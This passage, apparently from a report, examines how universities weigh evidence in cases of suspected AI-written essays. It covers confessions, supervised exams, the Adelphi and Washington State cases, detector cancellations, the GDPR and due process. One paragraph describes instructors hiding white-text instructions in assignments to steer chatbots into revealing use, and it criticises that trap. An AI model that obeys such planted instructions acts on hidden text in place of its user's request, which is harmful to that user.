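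Some people ask a chatbot whether it wrote the essay. Bassett and colleagues are right that the answer should carry no weight. Language models can't identify their own output, and the answer may be a confident yes even when the student wrote the work.

### Invented references, confessions and hidden instructions

An invented reference is better evidence of AI use, and Bassett and colleagues partly agree. They consider it suggestive but not conclusive, since a student could make up a source without AI. They add that whether the student used AI hardly matters, because submitting fabricated references is itself misconduct.

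An honest student is unlikely to invent a title, authors and a plausible identifier for an article that doesn't exist. An invented reference is also fairly independent of a Turnitin flag as evidence, because Turnitin leaves reference lists out of its AI score. But staff need to distinguish an invented source from a real one with the wrong year or a garbled title. Accurate references are only weak evidence in the student's favour, since some AI tools now cite real sources.

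Bassett and colleagues say that treating a confession as proof of the detector's accuracy confuses sequence with cause, and compare it to believing a horoscope because its prediction came true. Their argument is weaker when applied to the student, because a true confession is excellent evidence in that student's case even if the detector flagged the work by luck.

A confession is weaker evidence if students who didn't use AI often confess too. The Ohio teacher in NPR's report thinks about 75% of his students who used AI admit it. If 5% of those who didn't use it also confessed, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of 15. If pressure or the promise of a lighter penalty raised that 5% to 25%, the ratio would fall to 3. The panel can check a confession more easily if the student can show the chat or explain which paragraphs came from AI. A student who says only that they "used AI" might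 mean grammar software, so staff should ask what they used it for and record the answer verbatim.

Instructors sometimes hide an instruction for chatbots in an assignment, in tiny white text. Bassett and colleagues cite one university's suggestion to ask for a metaphor relating photosynthesis to a baseball team's 1957 World Series win. They object that such traps are dishonest, damage trust and will stop working as AI models improve. An essay containing that metaphor would still be strong evidence that the student had at least pasted the instructions into a chatbot. But a student using a screen reader might hear the hidden text and follow it in good faith, and an essay without the metaphor doesn't show who wrote it.

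Bassett and colleagues list kinds of evidence that they say can never establish misconduct, but they leave out invented references and failed oral checks. They call a student's inability to discuss their own work "strong evidence", which is more confidence than the research on oral checks justifies. They also describe a refusal to answer as strong evidence, although they insist elsewhere that silence must not count against a student under investigation.

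### Supervised exam results

A supervised exam shows what a student can do without AI, so a poor result may cast doubt on excellent coursework. Topaz and Bahl analysed a widely reported case at Brown University. In spring 2026, the economics professor Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced that the final would be supervised. The 59 students who took the final averaged 48.8 on it, compared with 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had broken the rules by using AI on the midterm.

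The large drop alone doesn't show this, because the final may have been harder or more stressful. Topaz and Bahl therefore checked whether the students who did best on the midterm also tended to do best on the final, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.06). When they simulated explanations other than cheating, such as exam nerves or a harder final, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.7. Two earlier studies, mostly of exams from before modern AI assistants, found correlations of nearly 0.6 between supervised and unsupervised results.

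So the midterm and the final almost certainly did not measure the same ability in the same way. Widespread AI use would explain that, but so would a final that tested substantially different knowledge and skills. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores can't show which explanation is right, how many students used AI, or which students did.

The data are especially weak evidence against an individual because, as with the exam results from the Purdue programming course, a pattern across a class doesn't show what each student did. A student who fell from 96 to 49 did about as expected for this class, whether or not they had used AI. It is also unclear why 27 students, of whom about 22 reportedly had perfect midterm scores, dropped the course or skipped the final. Some may have feared exposure, but enrolment had roughly tripled after Serrano announced the take-home format, so many may have joined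 for that format and left when it changed.

The papers themselves also contained evidence. Many proved one result with the same convoluted argument, although a short, direct proof was standard. ChatGPT produced the same argument when Serrano gave it his questions. A match this specific can be evidence about an individual student. But some study partners had submitted nearly identical papers with identical errors, so a student could have got the argument from a classmate.

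A supervised task is better evidence about one student when it tests the same skill as the suspect work and staff know how much classmates' results usually differ between supervised and unsupervised work. Serrano discarded the whole class's midterm marks instead of judging students individually, and made the final worth 80% of the course grade. He had said he would do this if the midterm and final results did not roughly match. This did not require him to prove who had used AI, but students who had honestly earned high midterm marks lost them too.

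## When the score became the decision, and how universities responded

University rules usually put at least two people between a flag and a lasting penalty. A case can still go wrong if each expects the other to weigh the evidence. This seems to have happened at Adelphi University in New York, in a case that a court record documents almost day by day.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with disabilities. A tutor from the programme helped him with an essay for a world civilisations course. He later sued the university over its response to the essay, and the judge set out the sequence of events in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026).

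| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | Newby submits the essay |
| 17 November | His professor, Micah Oelze, gives it a zero |
| 20 November | Oelze meets Newby, who denies using AI. Oelze reports him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby objects in writing and cites two other detectors that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written |
| 3 December | The academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, notifies Newby that Oelze "has found you responsible" and orders him to attend a plagiarism workshop |
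| 4 December | Oelze tells Newby he had expected LaCombe's team to make its own decision |
| 5 December | Newby appeals |
| 7 December | LaCombe rejects the appeal |
| 18 July 2025 | Newby sues |
| 28 January 2026 | Marber annuls the finding |

Oelze gave the zero three days before he met with Newby, so nothing Newby said at the meeting could have affected it. Newsday reports that Oelze gave the zero partly because he thought AI had written the essay. Oelze wrote that Newby admitted at the meeting to using Grammarly, but Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

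Oelze thought his report would start an inquiry, but LaCombe's notice treated it as the finding. In an email to Newby, who had already contested the claim once, Oelze wrote that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

Besides the score, the evidence included Oelze's report that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. Adelphi argued in court that he had relied on ten years of experience as a full-time professor. LaCombe told Newby that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found it met their standards of evidence. But reviewers who consider only the accuser's evidence can do little to catch a false positive.

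Marber found that Oelze's email undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and that LaCombe had failed to consider the two other detectors' results. She also objected that LaCombe had ruled on an appeal against his own decision. She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but she did not decide whether he had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

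Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring two scores from other detectors, so the ruling is hard to read as a victory over detection software. Those scores may have been weak evidence. If a detector clears half of all AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones, a clear result only roughly halves the odds that AI was used. LaCombe had to consider the scores, though he could reasonably have given them little weight.

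Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Few students could afford that to correct a mistake. The workshop was a mild sanction, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion.

Adelphi University started revising its advice to instructors in January 2025, a month after LaCombe rejected the appeal. Its *Guidance for faculty in reporting suspected GenAI misuse* (2025) states that a report records an investigation the instructor has already finished, which should prevent the confusion over who decides. An instructor's "gut" and a Turnitin score, even together, now justify only further investigation. The instructor should also describe features such as invented references, concepts the course hasn't covered, or a close match to a chatbot's answer.

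Under the same guidance, instructors should attach a Turnitin report to every AI case, so anyone who later reviews the case will see the score along with the other evidence. The guidance doesn't cover who should hear an appeal.

### Score-only cases at Washington State University

Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires an instructor to try to meet the student, then decide whether a violation is more likely than not and report it. The student can appeal to the Academic Integrity Hearing Board, a separate body that has overturned findings based only on an AI-detection score.

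The university cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026) reports in the memo announcing the decision, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, that the board found students "not responsible" in 33% of its AI cases from 2023 to 2025 because the detector's result was the only evidence. University policy already prohibited such cases. If these cases followed the usual procedure, an instructor had held each student responsible on the score alone before the board overturned the finding.

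The board could help only students who appealed. Others may have accepted a finding based on a score because they didn't know about the policy or found an appeal too daunting, and Davis gives no figures for them. He also doesn't report how many cases the 33% represents. The percentage doesn't measure how often the detector was wrong, because the board cleared these students on the grounds that a score alone wasn't enough, and some of them may have used AI.

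The memo's other widely repeated figure, about 1,485 false flags, is an estimate. Davis multiplied the 148,547 assessments Turnitin analysed at the university in fall 2024 by an assumed false positive rate of 1%. The calculation also treats all the assessments as human-written. If AI had written 15% of them, the same rate would give about 1,263 false flags, and a rate of 0.5% would halve that. The estimate still gives a fair idea of the scale.

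### Months of waiting at Australian Catholic University

A false flag can harm a student even if the university eventually clears them. Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She did not give a corrected total, but said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

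These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, that leaves 600 that didn't. Even if ACU had confirmed a breach in all 600, only about 600 confirmed breaches could have involved AI, or one in nine of the 5,400 AI referrals. So either the 90% is much too high, as Broadley suggested, or few AI referrals ended in a confirmed AI breach. Some may have ended in a lesser finding or a different kind of breach. Without ACU's full records, nobody outside the university can tell how many students it wrongly accused.

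Broadley also told ABC that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by ABC indicate the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone, and students' accounts also seem inconsistent with immediate dismissal. A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her. In the meantime, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job.

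A paramedic student whose essay had an AI-detection score of 84% submitted dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked what other evidence the university had, staff sent a copy of the essay without the detector's highlighting. Staff also asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. The paramedic student compared this to a police search without a warrant, but complied for fear of having to repeat the unit. Broadley said staff no longer ask for these materials.

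ACU eventually cleared both students. But the score seems to have been enough to start a process in which students had to prove their innocence, and for Madeleine the wait had much the same effect as a penalty. A rule that applies only when a panel decides the case can't prevent this. ACU would have had to reject referrals based only on a score before contacting the student, or release results while the case was still open.

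Broadley said investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been" and that ACU had since made significant improvements. Responding to one student's complaint, the university attributed the delays partly to staff shortages. In *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), ACU announced that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March 2025. By then, it had known about problems with the detector for more than a year, according to internal documents described by Bergin.

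### Rules and practice at the University of Melbourne

The University of Melbourne has kept the detector but doesn't allow allegations based on a score alone. On its web page for staff, it argues that critics often wrongly assume a high score automatically leads to an allegation. It also cites Turnitin's own 2023 tests, in which the detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents and flagged 0.7% of human-written ones. At those rates, a flag would be about 120 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for a human-written one.

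Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the university's student magazine, describes a student who received a formal allegation four months after submitting an essay. The evidence was a Turnitin score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. The hearing, held on Zoom, lasted about five minutes. The student recalls being asked only one question, whether there was any reason their writing "might have come up as AI generated", and being told that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

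This is one student's account, and it doesn't show that such short hearings are common. If it is accurate, the university technically followed its rule, because staff had a second piece of evidence. But that evidence was weak, since plenty of honest students reference inconsistently. The question was also a poor one, because a student can explain how they wrote an essay but can hardly know why a detector flagged it.

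Gregor Kennedy, a deputy vice-chancellor, told Farrago that the university requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report misconduct. The student union's advocacy service says many allegations in 2023 reportedly rested on the score alone, but staff training and policy changes in 2025 have improved matters. Both statements can be true if staff took a couple of years to bring their practice into line with the rule.

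A tutor who spoke anonymously to Farrago blamed a lack of time. Tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay, but properly investigating who wrote one takes about two hours. The tutor also described backlogs lasting months and pressure to refer fewer cases. Taking the rule seriously therefore requires unpaid work, which a tutor can avoid by citing a minor fault alongside the score and referring the case.

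### Six complaints to the OIA

On 15 July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints about AI. The OIA reviews how a university handled a case and usually doesn't decide for itself whether the student used AI.

| Complaint | What the university relied on | What the OIA criticised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student's essay | Detector report and comparison with other work | Some evidence not shared, planning notes not properly considered | Upheld |
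| International student who used Grammarly | A viva, after a Turnitin flag | No evidence shared before the viva, no chance to explain how they worked | Upheld |
| Dissertation with undeclared AI use | Student's admission, draft notes and responses | Nothing | Not upheld |
| International student who looked up synonyms | Turnitin flag and a viva | Viva answers misreported, drafts not requested | Partly upheld |
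| Postgraduate essay with false references | Turnitin flag and the references | No clear reasons for rejecting the student's drafts | Settled |
| MBA student's complaint about feedback | Information from the marker | Nothing | Not upheld |

In all four cases that began with a detector's result, the university took at least one further step. These steps failed because the student's own evidence didn't have a fair chance to change the outcome. In the Grammarly case, the viva covered only the subject of the coursework, and the student said a long delay had affected their memory of it. The OIA concluded that the university had relied on the viva alone, in effect replacing one insufficient piece of evidence with another.

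In the synonyms case, the university never asked for the student's notes and drafts, although it had promised to in its own procedures. The penalty was also severe, as the student was to retake the module and lose 10% of their overall degree mark. The OIA asked the university to reconsider, but accepted its separate finding that the student had colluded with someone else, because that person's help had gone beyond what the proofreading policy allowed.

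In the MBA complaint, it was the student who used a detector. They ran a marker's feedback on their dissertation through it, and the result indicated that AI had written part of the feedback. The university replied that such tools are not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how they had assessed the work. A student who can explain how they wrote an essay should receive the same treatment.

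The casework note published with the summaries restates that the burden of proof is on the university. The OIA also wants universities to share detection reports with students, identify any earlier essays used for comparison, explain what they think a file's metadata shows, and allow for the time that has passed before a viva. In Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025), Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity expert at Imperial College London, welcomed the guidance but said there was still "a huge amount of confusion" about how far universities should allow AI use.

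Six published cases can't show how often universities make these mistakes. In *OIA publishes a casework note and case summaries relating to AI*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) says it reviews a small number of complaints about AI, although universities report more AI misconduct cases internally. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light or the process teaches them what is allowed. Students must also complete the university's own appeal process first, as all five facing misconduct findings had tried to do, so many unfair cases probably never reach the OIA.

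### Switching the detector off

Many universities have responded by disabling detectors. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee did so in August 2023, four months after Turnitin released its detector, and explained why in its *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023). According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Vanderbilt estimated that around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022 could have been wrongly labelled. Like Washington State's figure, this was calculated as 1% of the total rather than counted from actual cases.

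Others followed, including the Australian National University and Western University in Canada in January 2024, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). Mount Royal's working group advises instructors to avoid detectors and plans to recommend disabling Turnitin's. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and one never adopted them.

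The University of Waterloo in Canada is one of the few universities to cite its own tests. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that staff found more than one human-written text that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. It doesn't report how many texts they tested, so the tests show that extreme errors happen but not how often. Waterloo also cited the cost, and research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language isn't English.

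Much of the research that Mount Royal cites dates from 2023 and 2024. Later tests of commercial detectors have not reproduced one of the cited findings, a 61.3% false positive rate for TOEFL essays. The evidence on missed AI text is also old but has held up better. In a 2024 study by Perkins and colleagues, Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50% to 7.9% after simple changes such as added spelling mistakes, and newer tests with humanizers have also found very high miss rates. A university therefore has better grounds for doubting that a detector is worth its price than for assuming that most flags are false.

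The number of universities that have dropped Turnitin is a poor measure of how many have rejected AI detection, because some left for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania did not renew its contract because Turnitin had changed the terms, according to Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Southampton in England are giving up Turnitin altogether, mainly over the possible use of student data for AI. Westminster, which is also leaving, did object to the detector's "probabilistic" results and the risk of false positives, but it also said that the plagiarism checker does little against AI-written work and that using several submission systems confused students.

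Instructors can't misuse a detector's score once the detector is switched off, but they can still accuse students. According to the law firm Steptoe, the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over alleged AI use in an exam. His professor relied on differences from his earlier writing and on ideas the classes had not covered, and did not use a detector. A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit because he had received detailed notice, had an advocate, and could present evidence and appeal. Newby lacked some of these protections, and would still have lacked them if his professor had accused him on a hunch.

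Instructors may also turn to other detectors. Davis wrote that Washington State does not endorse any AI-detection software and does not allow a case to rest on a detector alone, but did not write that the university prohibits all such software, as a professor there complained. An instructor could still paste an essay into a free detector, which may be less accurate than Turnitin's and may not protect the student's privacy.

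Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026 and encourages students to record how they write. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) recommends the university's version of Grammarly, including the Authorship function. A record gives honest students evidence to show if an instructor doubts them. But Grammarly can also rewrite text, so instructors need to specify how much of its help they allow.

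### Keeping scores with restrictions

Universities that keep a detector can limit how its scores are used. Melbourne doesn't allow a score alone to support an allegation. Washington State's rule applies to the misconduct case, so Melbourne's should protect students earlier, if staff follow it. Mount Royal's working group goes further and recommends keeping detectors out of misconduct processes entirely, even as support for other evidence.

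According to statements quoted by Token Runner, Yale University's teaching centre doesn't endorse AI detectors or enable them in its course software. Yale sometimes appears alongside these examples, but the statements don't establish whether a misconduct complaint there may cite a score from a detector used elsewhere.

The University of Chicago has taken the opposite course by giving all its instructors access to Pangram. The university's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* advises instructors to announce in the syllabus that they will use Pangram, promise students that no decision will rest on a score alone, and talk to a student before drawing a conclusion. They may then compare the work with the student's earlier writing, check the references and look at the version history.

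Chicago's instructors can scan every essay or only those they already suspect. Scanning every essay treats students equally, but at a false positive rate of 1%, it produces about ten false flags for every 1,000 human-written essays. If an instructor instead scans 50 suspicious essays, 30 of them human-written, the same rate produces an average of 0.3 false flags. The actual number could be higher if the polished style that makes the instructor suspicious also makes the detector more likely to flag an essay. Students the instructor is biased against would also get more scrutiny. Instructors don't have this choice when they scan through the university's course software, because it scans every submission.

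Lakehead University in Canada also accepts a detector's result as possible evidence but puts the student interview and other evidence first. Its *AI Detection Tools & Academic Integrity Investigations* recommends programs such as Pangram and Turnitin, which learn from examples, over free online tools that rely on simple measurements of the text. Park and colleagues' results for detectors that measure only predictability support this distinction.

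None of these restrictions guarantees a real review. Washington State prohibited score-only cases for years and still had them, and a weak second reason can satisfy Melbourne's rule. A restriction works better if someone other than the accuser checks the evidence before the student faces any consequences, and has enough time to do it.

### What staff lost and what happened to referrals

Washington State University's instructors learned mid-semester, with almost no warning, of the cancellation of Turnitin's AI detection. In the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a staff member passed on colleagues' complaints. Some had taken a flag as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or look for other signs of AI use. They missed the tool most in writing-heavy online courses, where they couldn't easily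 move assessment into a classroom.

The post also objected that the university had justified the cancellation largely by citing cases where instructors relied on the score alone, which its rules already banned. This criticism is fair, because those cases show that some instructors broke the rule but don't show that the detector was useless to those who followed it. The faculty also asked what evidence the university had that student distress was growing, and how representative that evidence was.

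The senate replied that the subscription had come up for renewal and acknowledged that faculty would have benefited from more notice. It cited student complaints about false accusations but gave no figures. It also agreed that instructors need more help judging when students have used AI appropriately, but could offer only continuing discussions.

In interviews at Chicago, instructors valued detectors for suggesting concrete points to raise with a student and for reducing manual checking, according to the University of Chicago's summary of preliminary findings by Li and colleagues. They found detectors least useful when the tools seemed to make judgements that depended on teaching or on knowing the student. The instructors said they never relied on a detector alone, but Washington State's hearing-board cases show that this isn't true everywhere.

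None of the universities described here seems to have published figures on misconduct referrals before and after it disabled its detector. At ACU, students were still complaining on social media about AI accusations in September 2025, six months after the university disabled its detector. One asked how else they were supposed to write a patient's heart rate. The posts suggest that suspicion continued without Turnitin's scores, but they are too few to show whether accusations became rarer or more accurate.

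Even a clear fall in referrals would be ambiguous. Suppose a university received 1,000 AI referrals a year with a detector and upheld 700, then received 400 without one and upheld 320. The share upheld would have risen from 70% to 80%, and 220 fewer students would have been investigated without a finding against them. But the university would also have upheld 380 fewer cases, and much of that drop may reflect AI use that went unnoticed. To separate the effect of dropping the detector from changes in students' AI use, the university would need to compare its figures with those of similar universities that kept their detectors over the same period.

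## What law and rules of evidence ask of the human decision-maker

Data protection law in the EU and the UK limits how universities can use detection scores. Universities can't change these limits as they can their own restrictions, and the limits can apply even when a person has signed the decision.

### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. A zero that keeps a student from earning their degree would probably have such an effect, but an invitation to talk about an essay probably wouldn't.

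EU data protection authorities have interpreted the word "solely" in Article 22 to mean that a decision falls outside the article only if human involvement is more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Having an instructor or panel impose the penalty therefore doesn't take a misconduct case outside Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. Much like detector vendors, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that calculating the probability was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German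 court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges wanted to avoid leaving loan applicants without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't. Students have a similar problem when staff can't explain why a detector flagged an essay.

No court seems to have applied the ruling to an essay detector. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score, so the same detector's score could count as a decision at one university and only as information at another. How reviewers handle flags known to be false is better evidence that a university draws strongly on the score than the share of flags they uphold. Reviewers might uphold 98 of every 100 flags because they defer to the score,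 or because they checked carefully and nearly all the flags were correct. Purdue's reviewers, for example, could judge each student's saved code for themselves, and they cleared only 4 of the 150 students at the top of their ranking.

Unlike a credit agency, a detector vendor may be processing data only on the university's instructions, in which case the legal duties would fall mainly on the university. A detection score also concerns a text that already exists, whereas a credit score predicts what a person will do. This difference probably matters little, because Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data in general, and the CJEU ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data.

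If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the decision is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A university would struggle to show that it needs automatic penalties to fulfil its contract with students, and students who can't realistically refuse aren't giving free consent. The prohibition applies even if no student invokes it. Under the GDPR's preamble, such decisions should not concern children.

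The student would also be entitled to an explanation. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must submit its claim to a regulator or court. A vendor's statement that no simple explanation exists for an individual result would be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain.

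### Proving that the review was real

Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The drivers challenged that claim in court. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that the review was much more than a symbolic act, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports. A university defending its claim that a person reviewed an AI-detection score would need records of what the reviewer examined, not just a signature.

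In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automatic deactivations, some temporary, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes the findings and says fraud suspensions were usually brief, Euronext reports. The decision suggests that a temporary measure can be significant enough to fall under Article 22. A European university that automatically withheld a flagged student's results, as Australian Catholic University did with Madeleine's during its investigation, might therefore be making an automated decision before any panel met.

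The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation making such a decision must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

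The draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out criteria for meaningful human involvement. It lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant. The right-hand column below applies the criteria to a flagged essay.

| The reviewer should | With a flagged essay |
|---|---|
| Act before the decision takes effect | A careful appeal panel doesn't make up for an automatic zero |
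| Have authority to change the outcome | The instructor can drop the case despite a high score |
| Understand the system's outputs and limits | The instructor knows whether "35%" is a share of sentences or a probability |
| Consider the relevant data | The instructor reads the essay and any drafts |
| Do this in every case | Checking one flagged essay in ten isn't enough |

The ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. This example could mislead universities, because the manager can check with the employee or a colleague whether the employee was late, while an instructor who only reviews a detection score has nothing comparable to check.

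The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions may still change. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator has already found a similar problem in recruitment, where many employers described their software as decision support but often had no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy.

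Once human involvement is meaningful, the Act's safeguards no longer apply, however much the score influenced the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty fills this gap. Under the 1976 *Tameside* ruling, a public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. Huq thinks an authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. For a university subject to this duty, that could mean finding out how often the detector flags honest work by students like its own.

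This duty would be useful but hard to enforce. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries, and a university could point to the vendor's published error rates. Huq is also proposing how courts should apply *Tameside* to AI, and writes about public authorities in general, not misconduct panels.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended for "detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Exam-proctoring software clearly fits that description, but an essay detector fits less well because it examines a finished text, often written at home over several weeks, and coursework isn't a test in the ordinary sense. A take-home exam is a test, though, so a detector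 intended for one might be covered.

Another entry in Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit it to evaluations that contribute to a final result, such as automated grading. A detector doesn't measure what a student has learned, though one intended to determine marks would come close to falling under this entry.

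A vendor could also argue that triage is only a "preparatory task", which the Act can exempt. That exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems in the high-risk education categories to profile people often. A vendor would say that its detector evaluates a text, but a student could reply that the text matters to the university only as evidence of what the student did.

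Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. Universities would have to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Awareness is a modest goal, because telling people that AI can be wrong is probably not enough, according to the Greek grading study. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 is the more useful protection for students in the EU.

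### Due process and contract in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22, so students usually challenge the university's procedure. Public universities are part of the state, and the Constitution forbids the state to deprive people of liberty or property without due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a student the charge even when the suspension is short. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and hear the student's side. The school may have to do more when the exclusion is longer.

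Courts generally use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what further procedures due process requires. They weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. A detector's false positive rate is directly relevant to the risk of a mistake. Letting a student see the report and dispute its reliability is a small burden, so a university would have trouble justifying a refusal in a serious case.

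Due process doesn't guarantee a correct finding. The University of Minnesota won against Haishan Yang because its procedure had been fair, and the court didn't need to establish whether he had used AI. Courts also require less procedure for academic judgements than for disciplinary ones, so an instructor who quietly lowers a mark is much less exposed to a legal challenge than a university that expels a student.

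These constitutional rules don't bind private universities. Their students often sue for breach of contract, arguing that the university broke promises in its handbook. Courts tend to ask whether the university substantially followed its own rules and acted in good faith, and they rarely second-guess academic judgement. In New York, students can also challenge arbitrary decisions through a special proceeding, as Newby did against Adelphi. Steptoe notes that the judge in that case relied on Adelphi's conduct code, which promised students due process.

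A private university's students may therefore have only the protections it chose to promise. They can enforce a written rule against finding misconduct from a detection score alone, while a university that promises nothing is safer in court. Steptoe nevertheless advises universities to guarantee students a chance to challenge a detector's reliability, because both public and private universities risk lawsuits if they don't.

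### Why a 97.5% chance might not be proof

These procedural rules don't specify how strong the evidence has to be. Under the balance of probabilities standard, misconduct must be more likely than not. In an example from Bassett and colleagues, AI wrote 300 of 1,000 essays and 97.5% of the detector's flags were correct, so a flag would seem to meet that standard easily.

The 97.5% is the chance that AI wrote the essay, but the panel has to decide whether the student broke the rules. If a tenth of the students with correctly flagged essays had used AI in a permitted way, the chance of misconduct would be about 88%. That is still far above 50%, so the objection to treating a flag as proof must rest on something else.

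Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether a bare statistic can prove what one person did. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets or witnesses. The organiser sues one spectator, and the chance that this person sneaked in is 50.1%. Most people think the organiser should lose. Otherwise, he could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

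The economics midterm at Brown University comes close to a real example. Serrano concluded that at least 50 of his 86 students (58%) had used AI. If he was right, a student picked at random was more likely than not to have cheated, but few people would accept a finding against that student on that basis.

One explanation is that proof needs a causal link to the individual, as Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a related test, called sensitivity, of whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. The rodeo's attendance figures would have been almost the same if this spectator had paid. And if spectators are liable on those figures alone, they have no reason to buy a ticket.

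A flag does much better on both tests. It comes from the student's own essay, and in Bassett and colleagues' example it would appear only 1% of the time if the student had written it. Witnesses make mistakes too, and panels still rely on them. So expressing a flag's accuracy as a percentage doesn't make it equivalent to the rodeo statistic.

But the 1% is an average across students. Suppose one student's natural style triggers the detector half the time. With the same base rate, a flag on that student's essay has only a 44% chance of being right, which is below the balance of probabilities. The flag is also nearly as insensitive for this student as the attendance figures, and the panel can't tell from the score that the student is unusual. Running the detector on several pieces the student wrote under supervision would help the panel find out.

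Martin Smith's explanation, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), is less favourable to detectors. If a witness says she saw a man climb the fence and he didn't, something must explain her false report, such as bad light or a lie. No such explanation is needed if a randomly chosen spectator turns out to have paid. A false flag seems closer to the spectator's case, because vendors expect detectors to flag a small share of honest essays in normal use. However, Smith's account may also rule out some DNA matches that courts accept.

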